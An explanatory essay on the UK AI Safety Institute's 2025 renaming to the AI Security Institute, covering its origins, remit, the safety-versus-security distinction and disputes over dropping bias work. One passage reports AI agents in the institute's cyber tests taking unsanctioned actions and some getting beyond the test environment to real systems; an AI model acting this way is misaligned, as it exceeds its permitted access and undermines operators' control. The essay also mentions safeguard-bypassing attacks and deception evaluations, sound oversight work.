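# From the UK AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute: what the 2025 renaming changed

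## How the institute began and what it is

The AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the British government. Its staff test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities, sometimes before the developers release them, and study ways to reduce the danger. It opened on 2 November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name on 14 February 2025, keeping the initials AISI. The institute describes its mission on its government web page as equipping governments "with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI".

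Observers have read the change from "Safety" to "Security" in three ways. Some hold that only the name changed. Others think the government narrowed the institute's remit, meaning the subjects it officially asks the institute to work on. A third group thinks ministers chose the word for political reasons, whatever work the staff continued to do. All three could be partly true. Judging them requires some knowledge of the institute before 2025. It had already changed its name twice, and it lost two of its three jobs the second time.

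### The Foundation Model Taskforce

On 24 April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, and the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, put an initial £100 million into a new Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are large AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text, images or other data and can do many different tasks. The UK government's press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, dealt more with industry than with danger. The taskforce was to build up "sovereign" British capability in the technology, bring it into public services, and make it safe and reliable. Ministers planned to spend the money on computing infrastructure and on buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. The press release presented safety largely as a condition for adoption, since businesses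 and the public would not adopt systems they did not trust.

The emphasis shifted within seven weeks of the April announcement. On 12 June, Sunak (2023), in *PM London Tech Week speech*, presented the same £100 million as proof that Britain was "dedicating more funding to AI safety than any other government". He also announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised the government "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes, and that Britain would host an AI safety summit later that year.

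Six days after the speech, the government named Ian Hogarth as the taskforce's chair. Hogarth had founded the start-up Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and since 2018 had co-written the State of AI report, an annual survey of the field. His investments in technology companies made him an awkward choice to lead a body that would test such companies' products. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, he agreed, among other steps, to sell his personal holdings in firms building foundation models or tools for making them safe. The chair would report directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. Ministers modelled the taskforce on the COVID-19 Vaccine Taskforce, which had authority to make decisions without the usual delays of a government department.

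### The first renaming, and the first hires

On 7 September 2023 the Foundation Model Taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce. "Frontier AI" is the government's term for highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, so the models it covers change as the technology improves. Twelve days later, the AI minister, Viscount Camrose, explained in a written statement (UK Parliament, *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update*, 2023) that the new name acknowledged the taskforce's role in evaluating risks at the frontier, including risks to public safety and global security. The renaming marked a change of emphasis, but Camrose listed the same three duties as before: safety research, strengthening British AI capability, and finding uses for frontier models in the public sector.

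Hogarth's recruits show the emphasis more clearly than the list does. According to the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report (2023), the department had employed only one frontier AI researcher in June, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join. Yarin Gal, a machine-learning professor at Oxford, then joined as research director. David Krueger of Cambridge, whose group works partly on alignment (making AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend), helped plan the research. Other recruits had worked at DeepMind and Microsoft, and at Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, three organisations best known for their work on the risks of advanced AI.

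Three of the advisory board's seven initial members held national security posts: the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, the deputy national security adviser for intelligence, defence and security, and the chief scientific adviser for national security. Two were AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano. The other two were Helen Stokes-Lampard, a senior doctor, and Matt Clifford, who was preparing the summit for the Prime Minister.

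By the end of October the taskforce had eleven partner organisations. ARC Evals had previously tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems for the ability to copy themselves and keep going without human help. Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm, worked on the overlap between hacking and frontier models. In its second progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) added Apollo Research as a partner, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, and said their joint work was about the "potential loss of human control over AI systems". Social questions got less attention. The Collective Intelligence Project lent two of its founders to design what the taskforce called social evaluations, and Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on social harms from AI, joined at the same time as Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's work on the governance of very advanced AI.

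Chowdhury soon left the role. Hogarth's *AI Safety Institute* (2024) reported in February that Chowdhury and the institute would work together in other ways, partly so that Chowdhury could focus on other projects. It also announced that Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, would lead the work on societal impacts, and that Geoffrey Irving, an alignment researcher from Google DeepMind, would become a research director too. Leung is still at the institute. In September 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced a second post for Leung, as security adviser to a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government.

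These names suggest that biological and cyber threats and loss of control had priority, and that fewer people worked on harms to society. They also show that intelligence and security officials were involved seventeen months before the institute added "security" to its name. The evidence is only suggestive, because a list of partners does not show how much money or staff time each subject received, and Hogarth wrote the progress reports partly to attract recruits.

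### Bletchley Park and the testing arrangement

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 and had a narrower scope than the phrase "AI safety" suggests. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's guide for the public, focused on two kinds of risk. Misuse is the risk that a person uses AI to do harm, such as a biological attack or a cyber-attack. Loss of control is the risk that people can no longer oversee, correct or shut down an advanced system whose behaviour has departed from what they wanted. The guide also mentioned misinformation, bias and mass automation, but left them to existing international bodies and each country's own policies. A British government had therefore separated misuse and loss of control from wider social harms in an official document more than a year before the renaming, though it did so for a two-day meeting rather than a permanent institution.

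Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the summit's declaration. On the second day, a smaller group discussed testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement on that session, lists the participants as ten national governments, the European Union, and leaders from Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. It does not list China.

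The group accepted that the risks of new frontier models need rigorous assessment before and after release. Developers would remain responsible for testing their own products. Governments recognised that they had a growing role in ensuring that outsiders also tested the models, especially for dangers to national security and public safety and for significant harms to society. They also planned to share results, where they could do so securely, with other countries where a model would be available.

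That was a statement of intent. The participants "recognised" and "acknowledged" things and set out what they "will plan to" do. The text does not require companies to hand over models by a certain date, specify how much access testers should get, or set out what happens if a model does badly. Three months later, Hogarth wrote that nine leading companies had "agreed to work with governments to test their next generation models", which made the understanding sound firmer than it was on paper.

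Companies cooperated, at least in part. The institute had begun testing unreleased models by February 2024. *Our First Year*, a review published that November by the institute's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, counts 16 models evaluated and lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that took part. The review does not give the number of models tested before release. There were also disputes over access, which are relevant to the political interpretation of the new name.

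### What the institute kept and what it left behind

Sunak had announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October, and it began on the summit's last day. In most respects it was the taskforce made permanent. Hogarth stayed on as chair, the taskforce's researchers became its first staff, and the advisory board moved across too.

The institute took over only part of the taskforce's work, however. Its founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it the taskforce's safety research and evaluations, which are systematic tests of models. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) kept the work of identifying new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening Britain's AI capability. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reported the split the next day for readers in the civil service. By November, the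 institute had only one of the three purposes for which ministers had allocated £100 million in April.

| Date | Name | Official jobs |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Foundation Model Taskforce | British AI capability; use in public services; safety and reliability |
| September 2023 | Frontier AI Taskforce | The same three, with more stress on frontier risks |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Institute | Safety research, evaluations and exchange of information |

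The institute lost its industrial role in November 2023, but its safety role became broader, at least on paper. The UK government's launch announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, promised tests for everything "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. The founding paper listed four areas for evaluation: misuse, societal impacts, loss of control and the strength of safeguards, which are the measures a developer adds to stop a model from giving harmful help. The institute took on social harms on the day the summit ended, though the summit's organisers had left them to others.

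Over the next year it grew into a working laboratory. By May 2024, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), it had more than 30 technical researchers, plans for an office in San Francisco and a partnership with its American counterpart. It had also released Inspect, its software for testing models, free for anyone to use. Other governments copied the idea and often the name. By November 2024, three months before Britain dropped the name, Ilott and Leung counted ten equivalent bodies in an International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

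### A part of government, and not a regulator

Ministers set up the institute by announcement, without an Act of Parliament, and published a policy paper on its functions. Its legal position dates from the Frontier AI Taskforce, which described itself as "functionally a part of" DSIT. The department's most senior civil servant answered for the taskforce's spending, DSIT ministers answered to Parliament for its work, and the Treasury controlled its expenditure as it did the rest of the department's. Because such an organisation has no statutory duties, ministers can rename it, move it or change its work without new legislation.

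The institute was part of DSIT until July 2026, when the Prime Minister broke up the department and divided its functions among others. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, responsibility for the institute went to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government and supports the Prime Minister. The reorganisation also created an AI Taskforce, unrelated to the 2023 taskforce, to drive overall AI strategy. Readers can easily get the institute's department wrong, because some of its published material is out of date. De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* as the institute's directors at the end of November, and the footer of the letter's web page still placed the institute in DSIT.

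The institute has never been a regulator. Donelan said so in a letter to a House of Lords committee on launch day, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), adding that the institute "will not determine government regulation". It does not license or certify models. The founding paper states that it will not designate any system as safe and will "not hold responsibility for any release decisions". If its testers find something alarming in an unreleased model, they can tell the developer and ministers, but the developer decides whether to release it. The institute can also share what it knows with bodies that have legal powers. Kanishka Narayan, the current AI minister, told a UK Parliament committee that the institute often speaks to Ofcom, the communications regulator, so that Ofcom can use its own powers earlier.

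The institute needs a developer's consent to examine a model before release, or to look deeper than a customer can. Once a model is on the market, the institute can test it as any customer could, and its first published results, in May 2024, came from models that were already public. According to the founding paper, the institute's research "will depend on access to frontier AI systems", which the government would "seek" from the companies.

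By the institute's first anniversary, the government planned to put it on a statutory footing, which Ilott and Leung called a critical step towards "the power and independence" it needed. Model testing was still voluntary in the summer of 2026. In July, MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reported that the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, praised the AI Security Institute's technical capacity but wanted a regulator that could compel access to models and set conditions for their release. Narayan defended voluntary testing the following month but did not rule out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

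### Safety and security

The institute's founding paper gave "safety", the word dropped from the name in 2025, a very wide meaning. It defined "AI safety" as the understanding, prevention and mitigation of harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, to one person or the whole world, and whether physical, psychological, social or economic. It defined "AI security" much more narrowly, as the protection of AI systems themselves from attackers who want to disrupt, damage or steal them, or leak information about them. The paper put both in the institute's scope from the start.

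Many engineers instead distinguish safety from security by intent. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, define safety as a system's capacity to avoid causing unintended harm, and security as its capacity to withstand deliberate attack. They draw an analogy with sending a message down a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, lets the receiver detect accidental errors. But an attacker can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match, so protecting against tampering requires a secret key. Their example of a safety failure is a medical AI system that protects its data well but has built-in biases. Their example of a security failure is a self-driving car that drives well in normal conditions but that a hacker can take over remotely. If the hacker crashes the car, the case is both a security failure and a safety failure, because a security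 breach has caused an accident.

Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全*, opens with the British renaming to point out that Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. Drawing on earlier work by Bloomfield and Rushby, Zhao distinguishes them by the direction of harm. Safety concerns what a system may do to its surroundings, and security concerns what threats in those surroundings may do to the system. The two tests often give the same result, but not always, and people in the field use the words more loosely than either test allows. Lin and colleagues note that the *International AI Safety Report*, the scientific review that Bengio chairs and for which the institute has provided the secretariat, counts malicious use under safety, and that some researchers also treat resistance to attack as part of safety.

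Loss of control is harder to classify as safety or security. In September 2026 Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament of several cases that summer in which AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had taken consequential actions their operators never intended. Some happened in the institute's own cyber tests, where staff recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 runs in late July. Some agents got beyond the test environment and reached real systems, though eWeek reported that the institute identified no resulting harm. These incidents fell far short of people being unable to stop a system, but they show on a small scale what the term means. Nobody had asked the agents to take these actions, so by the test of intention they are a safety matter. But the owner of a computer that an agent had entered without permission would probably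 call it a security matter, and the British government now counts loss of control under "AI security".

The choice of definition matters a good deal for the renaming. Under the government's 2023 definitions, using a chatbot to help make a biological weapon is a safety problem, and it becomes a security problem only if the person also attacks the model, for instance by breaking its safeguards. For Lin and colleagues, using a chatbot this way is deliberate exploitation, which belongs to security. The institute could therefore move its work on weapons from safety to security without changing any of its tests. It could not do the same with a model that gives worse advice to some groups of people than to others when no attacker is involved, because under all of these definitions that is a safety problem, not a security problem.

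## The government's case that only the name changed

In February 2025 ministers argued, in effect, that the institute's tests had stayed the same and only the word for them had changed. Peter Kyle, Technology Secretary since Labour's election win in July 2024, announced the new name on 14 February at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political and military leaders. He said the institute would set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. It would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's research organisation, to assess what frontier models can do in sciences with both peaceful and harmful uses. Kyle had told it to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether "open" (anyone can download them) or "closed" (the developer keeps control of them). Its staff would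 not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

"The work of the AI Security Institute won't change," Kyle said in the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. But the government explained the renaming in four official texts over ten days, and they differ on points relevant to his claim.

### Four texts in ten days

The press release and the speech are both from 14 February. On 24 February Kyle made a written statement to Parliament and sent a letter to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee.

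| Text | Bias and free speech | Loss of control | Models from any country | Work with Dstl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press release, 14 February | The institute "will not focus on" them | No mention | No mention | In the future |
| Munich speech, 14 February | Staff "are not looking into" speech or "deciding" what counts as bias | "Catastrophic"; to be avoided "at all costs" | Kyle has given the instruction | In the future |
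| Written statement, 24 February | The work "doesn't centre on" them | Risks may come "from the models themselves" | The institute "will take a leading role" | In the future |
| Letter to Onwurah, 24 February | The institute "will not focus on" them | Risks may come "from the models themselves" | Kyle has given the instruction | Already happening |

Someone who read only the press release would have concluded that the institute now dealt with people who use AI to cause harm. Every danger it lists involves human wrongdoing: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle promised protection "from those who would look to use AI against our institutions". The release doesn't mention AI systems escaping human control, which had been one of the institute's four areas for evaluation since 2023. The words "such as" introduce the list, so strictly it excludes nothing,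 but few people read press releases that literally.

Fortune (2025) reported the renaming on 13 February, before Kyle gave the speech, apparently working from the press release. Its reporter concluded that the institute "no longer appears to be focusing on potential for AI running amok", which was a reasonable inference from the press release alone.

The speech contradicted it a day later. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle named three things that the institute's scientists were studying: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and "how AI could undermine human control". He also discussed AI agents and the warning in the *International AI Safety Report* that danger may come from the models as well as from the people who misuse them. He said that losing control of advanced systems, above all artificial general intelligence (AI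 that can match people at most intellectual work), would be catastrophic. The speech gave the impression that loss of control was one of the institute's main subjects.

Kyle's speech also suggested that the institute would look further abroad. Early on, he cited DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, as an example of how suddenly AI moves. Later he praised American companies for taking security seriously and added that Britain had to scrutinise every model, whatever its "jurisdiction of origin". He also reported that every model the institute had tested was open to attacks that get round its safeguards, and that in 2024 models had for the first time answered sets of chemistry and biology questions at PhD level. The staff had done that work under the old name, which supports Kyle's claim more than his wording does.

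The written statement, headed AI Security Institute, makes the firmest claim of continuity of the four texts. Kyle told Parliament that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". Other parts of his department dealt with bias, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI systems, and through work on AI assurance, meaning checks that systems are safe and responsible to use. An MP who read only the statement would have concluded that the renaming corrected a misleading label and that nothing had been lost.

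Kyle's (2025) letter to Onwurah on the same day gave a slightly different account and did not claim that the priorities had always been the same. He wrote that the institute "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech", where the statement had "doesn't centre on". He also described the institute's scientists as already collaborating closely with Dstl, while the statement put that partnership in the future. The verb tenses are weak evidence, because officials probably drafted both documents from the same notes. Still, "doesn't centre on" describes work that staff were not doing much of anyway, while "will not focus on" could be an instruction to stop. The letter alone does not show which Kyle meant. The public could read it from 12 March, the publication date on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Correspondence from Secretary of State for Science, Innovation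 and Technology* (2025), after the press release had shaped a month of coverage.

Later official descriptions of the institute treated loss of control as the speech had. The AI Security Institute's job advertisement that spring for a *Criminal Misuse Research Scientist* listed "the possibility of loss of control" among its "risks with security implications". In a post about technical solutions soon after the renaming, the institute counted developers losing control of highly intelligent systems among the "security risks" it worked on. Baroness Lloyd, a minister in Kyle's former department, included "risks from autonomous systems" in an October 2025 parliamentary answer titled *AI Security Institute*. Ten days later, in answer to a question about superintelligence, she described the institute as the body that would help the government understand the "security implications" (Lloyd 2025, *Artificial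 Intelligence*). The omission from the press release therefore looks like a choice about presentation, or carelessness, rather than a decision to drop the subject.

### Why the government thought the old name was wrong

Kyle mainly argued that the word "safety" had hidden what the institute did. He told ITN he was renaming it to be "honest with the public about the work we're actually doing". In six or seven months as Technology Secretary, he had watched its staff examine the chemical, biological and radiological abilities of new models and work with the companies to reduce the dangers before release. He thought people should know about this work and would find it reassuring.

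Hogarth, still the institute's chair, supported Kyle, saying in the UK government press release that the "Institute's focus from the start has been on security." As a serving chair quoted in a minister's announcement, he was hardly independent. But unlike Kyle, he had been there from the start, and readers can check his claim against the institute's work in 2024.

Most of it supports him. Early that year, the UK government's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* named two kinds of misuse that the institute would test for: chemical and biological capabilities, and offensive cyber capabilities. The institute paid for outside help with the first. DSIT's *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations*, a notice for a contract worth about £950,000, sought researchers to develop tests of language models' knowledge of chemistry and biology that could be used for harm as well as good. The institute's first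 published results, in May 2024, covered four areas: cyber, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous systems. None covered bias, misinformation or any other social harm. That November, the government set up a Laboratory for AI Security Research to study how AI affects national security. Civil Service World's *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research* listed the AI Safety Institute among its partners, along with GCHQ, Dstl and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security.

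But the 2024 plans also included a workstream on societal impacts, under Chris Summerfield, to study what people use AI systems for and how interacting with them affects people. That November, Ilott and Leung still listed "the impacts on society" as one of five areas of testing. Hogarth's sentence fits the institute's first publications and its leaders' view of the gravest dangers, but it is less true of everything the staff had set out to do. "Focus" is a convenient word here, since an institute can focus on one thing and still do others.

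On 3 December 2024, ten weeks before Munich, Kyle gave evidence to Onwurah's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which published the session as *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024). He praised the institute for "delivering safety work" that kept pace with the leading companies and said that its expertise was "leading the way on understanding safety". He gave no hint that its name misdescribed it. In one way this helps the government's case, because Kyle used "safety" in December for the same tests he called "security" in February. But it also makes it hard to believe that the old name had troubled him for long.

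Kyle's second argument was that the institute's staff should not make political decisions. In Munich he said they "are not politicians – nor should they be". Whether a chatbot's answer about immigration or religion is fair depends on values that people dispute, and in a democracy they settle such disputes in public, through Parliament, the courts and regulators. The institute is poorly placed to rule on what may be said, because it does much of its testing in private, on unreleased products, by agreement with the companies that make them. If many people came to see its scientists as censors, fewer would listen to them about biological weapons.

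Kyle conflated measuring bias with ruling on it. A tester can count how often a model gives worse medical advice to one group of patients than to another without deciding what the law should treat as discrimination. The institute already separates the two in its work on weapons, where it measures what a model can do and leaves the decision about release to others. Its founding paper listed "biased outputs and reasoning" among the things to evaluate, so its founders evidently thought that scientists could study bias without making political decisions. Researchers outside government quickly objected to the change, as The Independent reported in *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

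Kyle's own plans from December also fit poorly with this argument. He had told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that he would make the institute an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day, with long-term objectives set in statute. This would keep it clear of "the rough and tumble of politics" and ensure it would not "have games played with it by any Minister of the day, including me". No such law existed in February, when Kyle, as a minister, used a speech to rename the institute and say which subjects its scientists did not study. He may have meant to take politics out of their work, but the principle would be more convincing if Parliament or the scientists had decided which subjects to exclude.

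The remaining argument was about public trust. Kyle said the new name matched "what most people would expect an Institute like this to be doing", which he shortened to "public expectations" in his letter to Onwurah. He reasoned that businesses will use AI only if they trust it, and that they will trust it sooner if they can see somebody competent looking for the worst dangers. Conservative ministers had said much the same when they funded the first taskforce in 2023. This is a sensible case for a body with a clear purpose, because an organisation whose subject ranges from biased answers to nerve agents is hard to explain and to hold to account.

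None of the four texts cites a survey or other evidence of what the public expected. The early coverage suggests that "security" confused people in a new way. To many readers the word means protection from enemies, which does not obviously include preventing a system from escaping its operators' control when no enemy is involved. Fortune took the new name as a sign that the institute had put loss of control aside. By July, UKTN (2025) was reporting that the rebrand had removed the focus on bias, free speech and copyright, although none of the four texts mentions copyright.

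### What was new and what was not

Kyle said the institute's work "won't change, but this renewed focus will ensure" that citizens are protected from people who would use AI against them. Elsewhere in the release, the department called the institute "revitalised" and the announcement a "reset", and Kyle referred to "the changes I'm announcing today". LBC's *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech* set his assurance alongside the line about bias and Sunak's 2023 promise that the institute would explore "all the risks".

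Kyle's assurance was fairly well supported, at least for weapons and cyber-attacks, if he meant that the institute would continue its existing tests and add more. But if he meant that only the name had changed, his own announcements show that he was wrong. How wrong depends on how much of what he announced was new.

The partnership with Dstl was the least new. Both organisations were on the list of partners for the security research laboratory three months earlier, and Kyle's letter refers to their collaboration as already under way. The Munich announcement may have given Dstl a more definite role in assessing the scientific abilities of models, but Kyle did not say when the joint assessments began. The two were still working together in November 2025, when Lloyd told peers that the institute "works closely" with Dstl and the National Cyber Security Centre, according to Parallel Parliament's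 record of the Lords debate, *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025).

The instruction to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed" was only partly new. Open models had been within the institute's scope since its founding paper, and Ilott and Leung wrote in 2024 that staff regularly evaluated models already available to the public. Staff can download and run an open model without the developer's agreement. The new part seems to have been testing models from more countries. "We're now starting to test models from around the world," Kyle told ITN. Outsiders can hardly judge how far this testing got, because Kyle said in Munich that the results would go to Britain's allies and not to the public. When Lloyd told the Lords in November 2025 that the institute had tested more than 30 frontier models, she named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as developers and referred to the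 rest only as "others".

The criminal misuse team was the real addition, though crime had come up before. The founding paper mentioned "cyber-criminality", and Hogarth wrote in May 2024 that staff were building tests of whether AI agents could carry out some forms of cybercrime from start to finish. But the 2024 plans had only the two misuse workstreams, and neither covered voice-cloning fraud or terrorist recruitment. By June 2025 the institute had a team to study such cases. Mai (2025), in *[Job] Research Scientist / Engineer opportunity in UK AISI's Criminal Misuse team*, wrote as one of its researchers that it investigated fraud, radicalisation and social engineering (tricking people into giving away money, information or access).

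The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, which the technology trade association techUK (2025) summarised for its members in May, three months after the renaming, describes a test of how readily models help with crime. Staff worked with other parts of government to write requests for technical help, some openly criminal and others possibly innocent. One was a request for ways to embezzle from a company without the auditors noticing. Staff reworded and repeated the requests to make a large set, gave them to a range of models, and had another language model classify each reply as substantial help, insubstantial help or refusal. A high share of substantial help would mean that the developer had not trained the model well enough to refuse.

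The researchers acknowledged that the test used only text and one question at a time, and that it measured whether a model would comply, not whether its answer would help a criminal more than a web search would. They planned studies with human participants to measure that help. The work was good progress for a three-month-old team, and some of the requests may well date from before the announcement.

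In other respects the team took longer to form than the announcement implied. That summer, in *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?*, the institute was still advertising for someone to lead the workstream. It described tests of generated audio, video and images as work in progress, and tests of consumer apps built on AI models as a plan. Child sexual abuse imagery had been the press release's main example of what the new team would tackle, but the May research agenda described it only as an "emerging area we are exploring". A fuller programme appears in the institute's advertisement from that December, *Research Scientist, Open Source Technical Safeguards*, for a job in the Societal Resilience team. The job involved working with the Home Office, Ofcom and the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds such images online and gets them removed.

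The leadership of the crime work is odder still, because ministers had presented the new team as the clearest sign of a turn towards security. According to the spring advertisement, its leader was Summerfield, who had run the work on harms to society since early 2024. In a 2026 advertisement for the Societal Impacts team, the AI Security Institute listed criminal activity among the risks that team studies, along with damage to trust in information and to people's psychological wellbeing. Crime was a new subject in 2025, so "won't change" was not literally true. But the institute gave it to someone who already worked there, and within about a year was describing it as another way AI can harm society.

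## The view that the remit was narrowed

Critics who thought Kyle had narrowed the institute's remit had two different concerns. Organisations that study the harm AI already does objected that the institute would no longer examine bias and discrimination. People who fear an AI catastrophe worried that "security" meant only protection from hostile users, and that nobody would check whether the systems themselves might fail.

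These critics would not usually be on the same side. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group worried about catastrophe, granted in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) that "the merit of preventing bias can be debated". Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, accused AI safety organisations and AI companies in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) of using "speculative" existential risks to loosen the standards that engineers apply to dangerous technology. The institute could have dropped its work on bias and kept its work on catastrophe, or the reverse, so each complaint needs its own evidence.

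### Bias as a safety failure

Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes a statement by Michael Birtwistle, an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute. Birtwistle objected that ministers had "explicitly cut out" bias and might leave the AI Security Institute with "a far narrower set of concerns and risks". He called the new work on crime "laudable" and accepted that every government must deal with threats to national security.

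Birtwistle counted bias as a safety failure, citing the *International AI Safety Report*, which treats bias, discrimination and loss of privacy as established harms. Kyle had relied on the same report for its warning that danger may come from the models themselves, and he said nobody yet knew the full extent of that danger. It is awkward to cite the report for its uncertain warnings and pass over the harms it treats as established. A minister could answer that the uncertain danger is far graver and that few other people in government can study it. That is a reasonable way to divide the work, provided somebody else takes on the established harms.

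Birtwistle doubted that anybody would address these harms. The government had promised to do so through the institute, and he thought it "unclear if there's still a plan" to address them elsewhere. By October 2025 he had put a more specific version of the argument to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. Computer Weekly reported him as saying that Britain regulates AI "only incidentally and not well" and has no regulator for recruitment, employment or much of the public sector. The gap matters more for bias than for fraud, because a fraud victim usually finds out and can go to the police, while a job applicant whose CV was ranked last by a model may never learn that one was used.

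He also thought the government was misjudging the public. He told The Independent that scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain showed how inaction could turn people against AI. Kyle had said that public expectations supported his own position. Neither man cited a survey in his statement.

The institute may never have been the right place for work on bias, because it mostly tests general-purpose models, whereas Birtwistle spoke of bias in AI "applications", such as the software that a hospital or an employer uses. But companies that build on a biased model can carry its bias into their products, and one of the projects Kyle cited in his defence found such a model.

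### What happened to the government's alternatives

In the letter to Onwurah, Kyle (2025) said his department was instead dealing with bias through its work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which ended the following month.

The Fairness Innovation Challenge was a single round of grants, which the department launched in 2023 with Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, and help from the data protection and equality regulators. According to DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025), it gave four projects a total of just over £465,000. That is about half the value of the one contract for chemical and biological tests that the department had advertised for the institute.

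The money funded some useful research. Coefficient Systems, a software company, and Bays Consulting studied how language models screen job applications. For each of four jobs, they wrote eight nearly identical CVs, changed only the names, and had each of nine models rank them 200 times. They found racial and gender bias, though its direction varied. One model favoured black candidates and women for a human resources post, and Asian candidates and men for a software engineering post. The models were general-purpose and the method resembles the institute's own test of compliance with criminal requests, so the institute would have faced no technical obstacle to running the study itself.

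Researchers at King's College London examined a model that hospitals were piloting to predict cardiac arrest. Using more than 10,000 patient records, they found that it did worse for people with short medical histories, including younger patients and emergency admissions. Hospitals had also under-recognised cardiac arrest in women, and the training data reflected this. The Open University found varying degrees of gender and disability bias in software that predicts how its students will do. A team at the Alan Turing Institute tested a model that judges the mood of financial news. DSIT says that all four projects found some bias, but the Turing team's result was mixed. The team found no significant gap between texts about richer and poorer parts of the world, but the model performed inconsistently on real news.

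The department published these findings on 3 December 2025 and called them a foundation for future work, but did not announce a second round or name a body to continue the tests. A week earlier, an MP had asked Narayan about making AI developers disclose the biases they discover. He replied that existing law already applied and that "we ran the Fairness Innovation Challenge", which Kyle had presented nine months before as the place where the department dealt with bias. Narayan then described the institute's contribution as reducing risks to national security.

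AI assurance lasted longer. It had belonged to the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, the government's hub for work on responsible technology use, which began in 2018 as the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Three weeks before the Munich speech, the unit announced in *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) that the department was dividing it up. Staff working on responsible AI in public services moved to the Government Digital Service, those working on assurance to the new AI Opportunities Unit, and those studying public attitudes to a digital inclusion team. That October, Murray (2025) confirmed in *Innovation*, an answer to a parliamentary question, that the arrangement still stood. The department said it was putting specialists closer to the people adopting the technology, and that may be true. The division also meant that no single unit was in charge of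 work on bias when Kyle told Parliament that his department handled it "in other places".

Ministers did put money into assurance, but as industrial policy. Later in 2025 they published a roadmap for the industry and created an £11 million fund for new methods. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cites the government's estimate that the British market could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right support. A private auditor can test a recruitment system for discrimination, but only if a customer asks and gives it access, and the rejected applicant is not the customer. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to help set standards for these firms, which they say would take it beyond its "current remit as a security research body".

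By 2026 the government's reply relied on existing law. In February Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), that equality and data protection law applied to AI just as it did to older statistical methods. The institute complemented those laws by studying models before release. Baroness Chakrabarti pointed out that the Human Rights Act binds only public authorities, and that Britain has no general system of prior approval for AI like the one it has for medicines.

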